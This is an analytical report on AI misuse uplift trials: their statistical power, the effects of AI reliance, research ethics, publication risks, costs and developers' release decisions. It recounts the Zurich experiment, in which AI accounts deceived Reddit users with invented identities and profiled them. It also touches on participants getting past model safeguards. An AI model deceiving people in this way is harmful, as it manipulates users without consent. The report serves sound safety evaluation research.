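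Removing people who admit to cheating can introduce a new bias, since they may be the most determined members of the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, whatever they did, and separately estimating the effect on people who followed their assignment. Suppose the model group leads by 6 points, and 90% of it used a model, compared with 15% of the control group. Assignment therefore changed model use for 75% of participants, so the estimated effect on them is 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 points. This assumes that assignment affected results only through model use.

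Participants' expectations can also affect results, because people who know whether they have a model may work harder or give up sooner. Hiding group assignments from graders and analysts does not prevent this. The guidelines also recommend recording participants' effort and giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group.

Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers must decide whether to treat participants' expectations as a nuisance or as part of normal use. The answer may differ between the groups. A real attacker with a model would also know they had one and might persist longer as a result, so an estimate of danger should include that part of the effect. But the disappointment of a participant denied a chatbot is mostly a product of the experiment.

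### How many participants does a trial need?

Power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. For a trial that counts successes, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the expected success rates in the control and model groups. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is (1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level), and z₂ depends on the desired power (1.282 for 90%).

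Before Active Site's trial, the team expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete all three core tasks:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 73

A slightly more exact formula gives 75, the number Hong and colleagues used. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. Its last column uses a two-sided test at the 0.5% level, because the guidelines recommend a P value below 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI.

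| Success rates (control and model groups) | People per group, one-sided 5% test | People per group, two-sided 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's plan: 18.8% and 40.4% | 73 | 141 |
| Forecasters' prediction: 12% and 27% | 116 | 225 |
| Doubling of the observed rate: 6.6% and 13.2% | 347 | 677 |
| Increase by a factor of 1.32: 6.6% and 8.7% | About 2,700 | About 5,300 |

With 6.6% of the control group succeeding, the trial would have needed about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, but its groups had 76 and 77. The last row uses the ratio that the researchers' combined analysis later estimated for the core tasks. If that ratio is the true effect, a laboratory trial of practical size is unlikely to detect it by counting how many participants finish.

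The team's planning assumptions were wrong mainly for two tasks. The team assumed that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, more than three times the actual rates. It also expected the models to help most with cloning, the one task on which the model group did worse than the control group. For cell culture it assumed 53%, close to the actual 55%, although Hong and colleagues describe the actual rate as much higher than they had anticipated.

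The experts and superforecasters in the companion survey predicted 12% and 27%, closer but still too high. At those rates, the trial would have had roughly a 75% chance of finding a significant difference. The forecasts came too late to change the trial's size because Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, when the trial was in its final month.

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, which would give better estimates of the success rate, or longer trials, which would give people more time to finish. Researchers could also choose an easier task. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% takes 43 people per group, about an eighth of the number needed to detect a doubling from 6.6%. But a task that 30% of novices can do with a search engine is probably a poor stand-in for building a weapon. Measuring progress through a hard task is often a better compromise,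 if researchers choose the steps carefully.

### When people won't work without AI

Forecasters also badly misjudged METR's trial of AI in software development, and the developers who took part made the same mistake. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

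| Source | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The interval around the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time. The result applies to programmers who already knew their projects very well, and Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows programmers in general. Even after finishing, the programmers believed AI had saved them time, and this finding is more useful for misuse testing. AI model developers often rely on expert testers' ratings of how much a model helped, and those ratings could be wrong in the same way.

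METR had difficulty repeating the trial. In August 2025, it started a new experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time taken by 18% among returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% among new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because more developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

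A trial can understate AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time on four tasks out of five and 60% on the fifth, and that all five would take equally long without it. The average saving is 20%, but the trial will find only 10% if developers hold back every task of the fifth kind. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how large this bias could be in the experiment's data. Under assumptions chosen to favour large benefits, adjusting for missing tasks and developers raises the estimated speedup from about 6% to about 20%.

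Some of the reluctance may have been due to METR cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and tasks set by the researchers. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join.

Misuse trials usually set the task and assign people, rather than individual tasks, to conditions, so they already have this last problem. Active Site's trial excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so participants had to accept that they might do eight weeks of laboratory work without AI. That probably deterred few people in 2025. As more people come to depend on AI, the remaining volunteers may be those who expect the least from it, in which case a trial would underestimate uplift among keen users. Reliance on AI could also bias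 the result upward, because people who normally ask a chatbot may have become worse at searching for themselves. A control group of such people would make the model look more helpful than a control group of web users from 2021 would have.

One of Paskov's interviewees suggested studying gradual product releases, in which some customers get access before others for reasons unrelated to their skill. Researchers could compare the two groups without asking anyone to give up AI. This could work well for measuring AI's effect on productivity, but hardly at all for weapons, because attackers are few and hide what they do.

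### Today's average user and the worst case

A trial measures how well people use a model now, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know how well people might use it over the next few years, after more practice. Better tools may also appear by then, such as an interface designed for laboratory work or software that runs part of an experiment automatically. An interviewee complained that people confuse the question of current use with the question of future use.

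An average can also hide large benefits to a few people. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task without a model. With one, nine in ten people still have a 5% chance, but the one in ten who are unusually good at using AI have a 50% chance. The group's success rate rises to 9.5%, a risk ratio of 1.9, while the skilled users are ten times as likely to succeed as before.

A trial's average uplift would correctly estimate the number of extra successes if attackers resembled the participants, but people who choose to attempt an attack with AI may well be more motivated and more skilled at using it than a typical volunteer. For the most destructive weapons, one success may be enough to cause catastrophic harm, so the most capable user matters more than the typical one.

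Looking for skilled users within an ordinary trial takes many participants because, according to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of participant requires about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. A more direct approach would be to add a third group with extensive coaching, the best available tools and a model that does not refuse. Comparing this group with the ordinary model group would show how much practice and tools could add. It still would not reveal the worst case, because researchers can only provide the tools and techniques they know about.

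A large effect in a trial is strong evidence of danger, since a real attacker could use the same help and perhaps find more. A small effect is weaker evidence of safety. That evidence is strongest when the participants were skilled with AI and highly motivated, and when the interval around the result excludes an effect large enough to matter.

### Standards for running and reporting trials

The guidelines' 33 recommendations include many of these remedies. Researchers should name one main outcome in advance, say how large an effect must be to matter in practice, balance the groups for skill with AI, log who uses which tools, and publish effect sizes with intervals. The guidelines come from fields with long experience of trials, but nobody has yet shown that following them improves studies of AI.

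The rules also require far larger trials than most teams have run. When researchers have no earlier results, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.5% significance level with 90% power takes about 210 to 370 people per group. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 people in total.

The argument for the stricter level is that early studies set precedents, and a young field with few agreed methods can easily produce false positives. For misuse, however, the stricter level may make trials too likely to miss a real effect. At the 0.5% level, Active Site's trial would have had about a 55% chance of detecting the large effect it was designed to find, instead of 90%. The guidelines reduce the problem somewhat by treating P values as a matter of degree, with labels such as "suggestive"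 and "strong" instead of pass or fail.

A developer deciding whether to release a model often needs evidence that uplift is below some limit. An ordinary significance test cannot provide this evidence. For small or absent effects, the guidelines suggest an equivalence test, in which researchers set a limit in advance and check whether the data rule out a larger effect. If the control group's success rate is 6.6% and the model makes no difference, a trial would need about 240 people per group to have a 90% chance of showing that the model adds less than 6.6 percentage points.

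Readers can also use the guidelines, which include a template for stating a result, with spaces for the participants, task, type of AI access, effect size and interval, comparison, and study length. For Active Site's trial, it would read roughly as follows: among novices working alone in a laboratory, access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed the rate of completing three core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet without AI, over eight weeks. If a reader cannot fill in the template from a developer's report, the claim is probably broader than the evidence.

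Reports often leave out what the template requires. One interviewee said that developers' reports make it hard to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat an exam or planned a project. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, addresses such omissions, but its 28 criteria are for benchmarks and do not cover everything a reader needs to know about an uplift study. For uplift studies it offers only provisional advice. Researchers should report:

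- how they chose the task, and whether specialists helped
- how they defined "novice" and recruited participants
- what the trial was too small to show
- how they prevented and recorded rule-breaking
- what experience and training in AI participants had
- which models and tools participants used, and whether safeguards were on

Where security prevents publication, the standard recommends that developers show the details to an independent body.

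One benchmark criterion that would be just as useful for trials requires developers to state what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before seeing the results. Readers should also check that a result above the limit was possible, which it was not for the upper limit in Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial.

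## What are the ethical problems of these studies?

A study of AI misuse can harm its participants and the people whom researchers deceive or target. It can also harm outsiders if someone later misuses the skills participants learned or the published findings. Research ethics committees mainly protect participants and give much less attention to outsiders, although danger to outsiders is the reason for running these studies.

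### Participants

Active Site's laboratory trial had the usual safeguards for research with people. An institutional review board, a committee that decides whether such research may go ahead, approved the plan and every later change to it. All participants gave written consent, and Hong and colleagues told them they could leave without penalty and keep the pay they had earned. They received an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study. The bonus may have slightly weakened the right to withdraw, because people who left early presumably lost the bonus.

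Participants worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second of four containment levels, which is meant for moderately hazardous material. They had to complete safety training online and in person before they started. The virus and bacteria they handled do not cause disease, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens.

Uplift trials have an unusual safety problem because researchers want to see whether novices can work out the tasks by themselves. Active Site taught participants how to stay safe but not how to do the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, recommend watching participants at all times and choosing a task that stays safe if it goes wrong in any likely way. By their standard, a task is unsafe if combining its harmless materials would create a hazard, even if the instructions never call for combining them.

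Some participants may also find it hard to refuse to take part. The Los Alamos volunteers worked for the laboratory that ran the study, and Meta recruited its own employees for its hacking trial. Privacy is another concern. Active Site recorded participants' conversations with models, their searches and the programs they used, and labelled the records with codes instead of names. Before they consent, people need to know who will see such records and what researchers will do if a conversation suggests that someone intends harm. Planning exercises pose little physical danger, but in some, people spend many hours imagining a catastrophic attack, which could be distressing.

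A badly designed trial exposes people to these risks for little benefit. The US regulation *Protection of Human Subjects* (45 CFR 46) therefore makes sound research design a condition of approval. Active Site's design was careful, but the researchers later estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They could not have known this in advance, but anyone who now repeats the trial at the same size would know it.

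### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people without their knowledge or consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum with almost 4 million users.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers replied to 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned one of three kinds of AI-written comment. For one kind, a language model read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model used these guesses to tailor the argument. The researchers excluded 583 of the posts from their analysis because they had been deleted. Deleting a post was the closest its author could come to withdrawing from the study, but by then the researchers had already replied to the author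 and, in some cases, profiled them.

The accounts also invented personal histories. Some claimed to be a black man or a survivor of sexual assault, a forum moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A researcher had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before it appeared, so the team must have considered these claims acceptable. According to iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the models that Reddit users had given informed consent.

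The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The researchers wrote that the committee had approved their study, but the university told 404 Media that the committee had warned that it would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university also said that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding". An American board working under 45 CFR 46 has more power, because the institution cannot overrule its rejection of a study.

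The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They complained to the university and called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI and automated accounts. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts and made formal legal demands. The researchers replied that the benefits outweighed the risks. The Decoder reports that the ethics committee issued a formal warning but that the university defended the study. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers then decided not to publish their results, and the university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities beforehand.

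The researchers had a serious scientific reason for secrecy, because most persuasion studies use paid volunteers who know they are being observed and may behave differently as a result. But a realistic setting did not require false claims to be a survivor of assault. Beyond any change of opinion, the study also harmed people who had shared their views and experiences with accounts they believed were human, and it gave members of the forum more reason to distrust one another. Withholding the results could not undo this harm. The researchers' summary is still available, and other writers still cite its figures.

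### Studying deception with consent

Researchers can study deception among people who have agreed to join a study. Hackenburg and colleagues hid whether a participant's partner was human, and Velez and colleagues ran an experiment with eight weeks of covert argument. The eight-week experiment raises some of the same concerns as the Zurich one but, unlike it, did not involve an online community without asking its members.

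Consent was weaker in the phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, whose participants had agreed only to marketing emails. Researchers can tell participants less beforehand when a study depends more on surprise. In this study, a full warning would have made people more suspicious and probably lowered the click rate.

45 CFR 46 exempts some brief, harmless behavioural experiments from its requirements, but the exemption covers deception only if participants agree in advance that researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose. Under this compromise, participants know that some deception is possible but not what form it will take. This probably makes them warier at first, though the effect may fade in a study that lasts for weeks.

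OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView rather than on live subjects, as the forum's moderators pointed out. The test relied on contractors' ratings, which made it less accurate, but it deceived nobody. As a compromise, researchers could experiment in a live community after asking moderators for permission, announcing that AI accounts will be active at some point during the next few months, and letting members opt out.

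### What review boards leave out

US rules that protect research participants do not cover outsiders whom a study might harm. 45 CFR 46 defines human subjects as living people whom researchers interact with, or whose identifiable private information or biological samples they use. Someone who might fall ill years later because an attacker learned from a study is not a human subject. Review boards weigh "risks to subjects", so they do not have to consider that person's safety.

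Under Section 46.111(a)(2) of the regulation, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within their responsibility. This is sensible for most research. Without it, a board could block a study of drug laws because its members disliked the policies that might follow. For an uplift trial, however, it means the board should disregard the possibility that an attacker will use the findings.

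The same section allows boards to count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit. A board can therefore count an uplift trial's value to governments trying to prevent attacks, but it is not supposed to count the chance that the same knowledge will help an attacker.

The instruction applies less clearly to skills that participants learn. "Knowledge gained in the research" most naturally means the study's findings, not a novice's new ability to grow cells. But the risk that the novice later harms someone else is still not a risk to a research subject.

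The regulation also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded Active Site, so this regulation probably did not require it to seek approval. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without federal funding may not need formal review, but they recommend review to establish the legitimacy of the work. Some government studies can also proceed without review, because the regulation's definition of research excludes authorised activities in support of defence, intelligence or other national security missions. The Los Alamos team obtained a review board's approval anyway.

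### Other reviews of biological research

Other reviews deal with biological hazards more directly. Institutional biosafety committees check whether a laboratory can handle its materials safely, and Active Site had one. In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, proposed a new biosafety policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The policy would strengthen these committees and extend the agency's rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed in October.

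In July 2026, the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. According to ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, it replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens. The new policy ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* summarises as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. It also tightens oversight of research with foreign countries and organisations that the government considers a concern.

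CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November and currently covers only federally supported research. A working group will consider measures for privately funded work. A trial like Active Site's would probably fall outside the policy even if it were federally funded, because nobody in it made a pathogen more dangerous.

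For AI, the policy calls for monitoring rather than a funding ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a planned group of federal agencies that will follow developments in AI and biology, including research done entirely on computers. The group could take an interest in uplift trials, but monitoring the field would not mean approving each study.

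| Review | What reviewers consider | Does it cover a privately funded uplift trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Review board under 45 CFR 46 | Risks to participants and the value of the knowledge | Usually not required, but researchers can seek it |
| Institutional biosafety committee | Whether the laboratory can handle the materials safely | Depends on the institution and local rules |
| July 2026 policy | Whether the work makes a biological agent more dangerous or involves foreign partners of concern | Not at present |

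Rules on buying DNA have a similar gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the new screening system, which covers federally funded science, to everyone. None of these reviews requires anyone to check whether a privately funded trial could teach an attacker something useful, so researchers have to arrange that check themselves.

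### Training novices and vetting them

A laboratory trial gives novices practice in skills that an attacker might want. In Active Site's trial, 95 people succeeded at cell culture. Far more people learn such skills every year in biology degrees, so the trial added very little to the danger, unless it attracted people who wanted to cause harm.

Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack. A trial with 153 participants typical of the population would then have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of including such a person. If an advertisement for free laboratory practice made would-be attackers 100 times as common among participants, the chance would be about 1 in 65. That would be uncomfortable if the trial taught people to make a weapon, but much less so if it taught techniques from an undergraduate course.

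Active Site advertised for participants at universities, on social media and at community events. Its published entry criteria cover age, availability, English and laboratory experience, but don't include a background check. Omitting one seems reasonable for a trial that used ordinary techniques and a harmless virus. A check can find a criminal record or a false identity, but it is poor at detecting intentions, and few people who would attempt an attack have done so before. Strict vetting could also make participants less like the attackers they stand in for.

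Researchers have more reason to vet participants who plan an attack with a helpful-only model. After two days, these participants may have a better plan than they could have written before, and experts may know how to correct its remaining errors. Researchers can limit what people learn by spreading the work across different biological agents, as OpenAI did in its planning trial.

Researchers can also restrict access to the model. Active Site's participants could use models without safety classifiers only on the study's devices and during study hours, and the researchers recorded their use. Someone could still have asked about a more dangerous subject and remembered the answer. The added risk depends on how well public models are safeguarded. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues showed no sign of difficulty getting past public models' safeguards, so a helpful-only model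 might have helped them little more. As those safeguards improve, giving participants an unrestricted model becomes riskier, and vetting and supervision should become stricter.

### Stand-in tasks

Most of these precautions would be inadequate if participants worked with a dangerous pathogen. Researchers therefore use stand-in tasks that require similar skills but produce something harmless. Active Site used a harmless virus and disconnected tasks, so an accident would have done little damage and participants who succeeded did not gain a weapon.

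Romero-Severson and colleagues rank five qualities of a good task by importance, with safety first, ahead of how well the task separates people with AI from people without it and how closely it represents a real threat. When the real concern is a toxin, for example, they suggest measuring how much of a non-toxic compound someone can produce.

A stand-in task can overstate or understate the danger. It may be easier than the real task, which makes novices look more capable than they are, or it may leave out the parts where a model would have helped most. Researchers can't measure the difference directly without having novices attempt the real task, which the stand-in is meant to avoid, so they have to rely on specialists who have done the dangerous work legitimately and can compare the two.

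Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making safe tasks harder by limiting participants' time, withholding some materials or mislabelling samples, so that people without AI are less likely to succeed. Mislabelling would test whether a model helps someone diagnose a puzzling failure, but it also deceives participants. A false label in a laboratory full of beginners is acceptable only if every possible mix-up is harmless, and participants should agree beforehand that some of the information they receive may be wrong.

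### Deciding what to publish

Researchers need to publish enough for others to check their work, but true information can also help an attacker, a risk scholars call an information hazard. In their impact statement, Zhang and colleagues discuss one kind, the "attention hazard", in which publication draws attention to a dangerous possibility.

The researchers justify publication by a principle they call "informed openness". In their view, withholding the result would hide a fast-changing risk and delay better safeguards, training and access controls. They report combined results and leave out any detail that would help someone carry out an attack.

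This argument is convincing for the main finding, that models can help novices, because AI companies had already warned of this publicly. It is weaker for findings about behaviour, which can help an attacker even without laboratory detail. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that refusals often hinder people less than plausible but wrong answers do, because people recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. Developers could use that finding to design safeguards, although deliberately wrong answers would also mislead honest researchers. An attacker who read about the finding would know to check the model's answers more carefully.

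Active Site let an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security decide whether to publish the trial's results. The board assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication. The trial's methods section reports this decision but not the reasons for it. Hong and colleagues consider the results valuable because earlier policy discussions had relied mainly on theoretical projections. They also published their analysis plan and code.

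Two of the ten board members represented funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. The companies had an interest in the result because a finding of little uplift would make their models look safer. Two members could not outvote the other eight, but a board without funders would have been more independent. A board could also set its publication criteria before anyone sees the results, which would make it harder to publish reassuring findings while withholding alarming ones.

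Selective publication could seriously distort the evidence. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. If seven of ten trials found that a model raised success by a factor of 1.2 and the other three found a factor of 4, withholding only those three would lower the published average from about 2.0 to 1.2. Nobody outside the field knows whether unpublished trials have larger effects than published ones, but trials with large effects are the most likely to raise security concerns.

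Paskov and colleagues recommend tiered access, in which the public, outside reviewers and governments receive different amounts of detail. The recount of Active Site's cloning results shows why this is useful. Rodriguez and colleagues needed participants' notebooks to find the mistaken choices of materials, because average scores would not have revealed them. Publishing every notebook could have exposed participants' private records, and in a more sensitive trial it could have helped attackers. A small group of trusted reviewers could make the correction without either risk.

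### The risks of not running trials

Not running these studies could also harm people. Without them, a developer may underestimate how much its model helps attackers and release it with weak safeguards, or overestimate the danger and block useful answers to doctors and biologists. The American Society for Microbiology raised a similar objection to the July policy, warning that bans on broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

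Trials expose far fewer people to a model than a public release does, which favours running them. Active Site gave 77 people supervised access to models for eight weeks, and they worked with harmless materials. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, a company that releases a model to 100 million people would reach about 100 would-be attackers. The small, controlled risk of a trial is easy to justify if it helps the company avoid the much larger risk from release.

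The justification for a trial depends on whether it can influence a decision. If a developer would release the model with the same safeguards whatever the result, participants take risks and practise sensitive skills with little benefit. The same is true if the trial is too small to detect a worrying effect, or if nobody responsible for safeguards sees the results. A review board or advisory board could reasonably ask researchers which decision their trial might change, and what result would change it.

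Protecting possible future victims does not justify every method. The Zurich researchers also believed their work would help protect people from manipulation, but they exposed people to its risks without giving them a chance to refuse, whereas Active Site's participants chose to accept the risks of their trial. People outside a trial who could be harmed by it cannot consent in the same way, so researchers have to protect them by making the task harmless, limiting what participants learn and having someone independent decide what to publish.

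## What do trials cost, and can release decisions wait for them?

A laboratory trial with novices costs about as much as a good benchmark, but it takes far longer than developers usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. AI companies have therefore based their biological safeguards mainly on benchmarks, expert opinion and small written trials. They have often applied stronger safeguards without knowing whether a model needed them.

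### Money and staff

Luca Righetti of METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the roughly 700 people needed to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate would cost about $8.7 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because task design and ethical approval cost about the same however many people take part.

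The main financial advantage of a benchmark is that developers can run it again on every new model. Righetti argues that this advantage is smaller if much of a benchmark's value came from showing that models did worse than experts, since models now overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months. A $2.9 million benchmark that helps to rule out danger for three years costs just under $1 million a year. If models overtake the experts after six months, it costs the equivalent of $5.8 million a year, more than the $3.8 million for two trials like Active Site's. The benchmark would keep some of its value after that, because it could still rank models.

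Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and run the study. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run trials themselves, but few people have experience of this work. Righetti wants permanent teams that can reuse what they learn, and thinks people who are good at operations are especially scarce. His article also advertises jobs at Active Site, so he is not neutral, but his argument is plausible because a funder can provide $1.9 million much faster than a new team can learn to run an eight-week laboratory study.

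He also says that adding another model to a trial is easy once researchers have recruited participants. This is true if every participant can use all the models, as in Active Site's trial, but not if each model needs its own group.

### Trials and release dates

According to Righetti, developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. During Active Site's eight-week trial, companies launched four new frontier models. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which was newer than any model in the trial.

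Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. That is enough time for a written trial with 16 hours of work per person, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial.

Even the written trials took too long for Anthropic to run on the final model. It used an earlier snapshot, a version saved during training, and chose it partly based on its scores on automated tests. Because the snapshot and the released model had similar scores, Anthropic concluded that their dangerous capabilities were comparable. That inference is reasonable for two versions of one model, but applying a trial's result to a new generation of models in this way would be much riskier, because nobody has measured how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise.

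### Trials twice a year

Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes testing several models per trial and running trials about twice a year at first, then more often. Developers would still run benchmarks before every release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out. Between trials, developers could also replay novices' old conversations on new models. This is cheaper, but simulated users have so far been poor substitutes for people.

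Even with two trials a year, a model released just after one had started would have to wait six months for the next. Participants would take about two more months to finish, and researchers would then have to analyse the results. Researchers could instead add the model to the trial already under way, as Active Site did, but participants would then have less time to use it.

The proposal therefore depends on whether a release can be reversed, at least to a meaningful degree. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. He doesn't think the plan works if the gap between trials is too long, the possible harm during it is too great, or nobody can undo the release.

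Open-weight models fail this last condition. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, so anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer's safeguards. If a trial found large uplift six months after release, the developer could warn governments but could not recall the copies. To base the release decision on human evidence, the developer would have to run a trial before release or rely on earlier trials of closed models with similar benchmark scores. Even with a closed model, an attacker keeps whatever they learned before the developer tightened the safeguards.

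### Deciding without a trial

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. That May, Anthropic applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 while acknowledging that it did not know whether the model needed them. These protections included automated filters that screen questions and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

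Anthropic had begun the work earlier. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require this level, but that the company expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Evidence from human participants had some influence, since the result of the Opus 4 acquisition trial was close enough to Anthropic's lower limit to concern the company. But Anthropic did not wait for a trial in which people did laboratory work.

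OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its "High" threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, reasoning that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold.

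Seven outside experts had each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most, and thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These opinions could have supported a decision to wait. Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5, again without definitive evidence.

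By September 2026, OpenAI was still relying mainly on benchmarks to decide whether a model could help novices. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew on red-teaming, external testing and earlier laboratory studies, and ran four written tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
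| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and treated Astra as High. Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on what the model might know. OpenAI thinks this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both, which would leave one test above the threshold and one below it. The company accepts that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", so its position is to apply safeguards first and review them if evidence from human participants arrives.

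Anthropic also found it "hard to be confident" about the CB-1 threshold for Mythos Preview, but applied strong filters anyway. The model had saturated many of the tests with objective scores, and Anthropic acknowledged that it increasingly relied on subjective judgement instead. It withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability, not its knowledge of biology.

Other developers have applied safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds, as a standard part of development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta could not rule out that its Muse Spark model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological threat if released without safeguards. Meta therefore classed the unprotected model as high risk, but judged the remaining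 risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower.

Developers can also decide that a trial is not worth running. Anthropic explains in its Mythos 5.1 card that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This saves effort on a model that is only slightly better than the last. But OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT agent applies here too, because several small improvements can add up to a large one. A developer could address this by running a trial whenever benchmark scores had risen by a set amount since the previous trial.

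### Too few experts and no outside check

Anthropic already treats its leading models as having crossed the threshold for helping novices, so the harder decision is now whether a model crosses CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts. Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

MCNAIR's September 2026 review of Mythos 5.1 agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but criticises Anthropic's heavy reliance on subjective ratings from a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten in some exercises and only three for chemistry. Two of the three chemists thought the model comparable to an expert, and the third gave it 0. If one of the two had also given it 0, the median rating would have dropped from 3 to 0.

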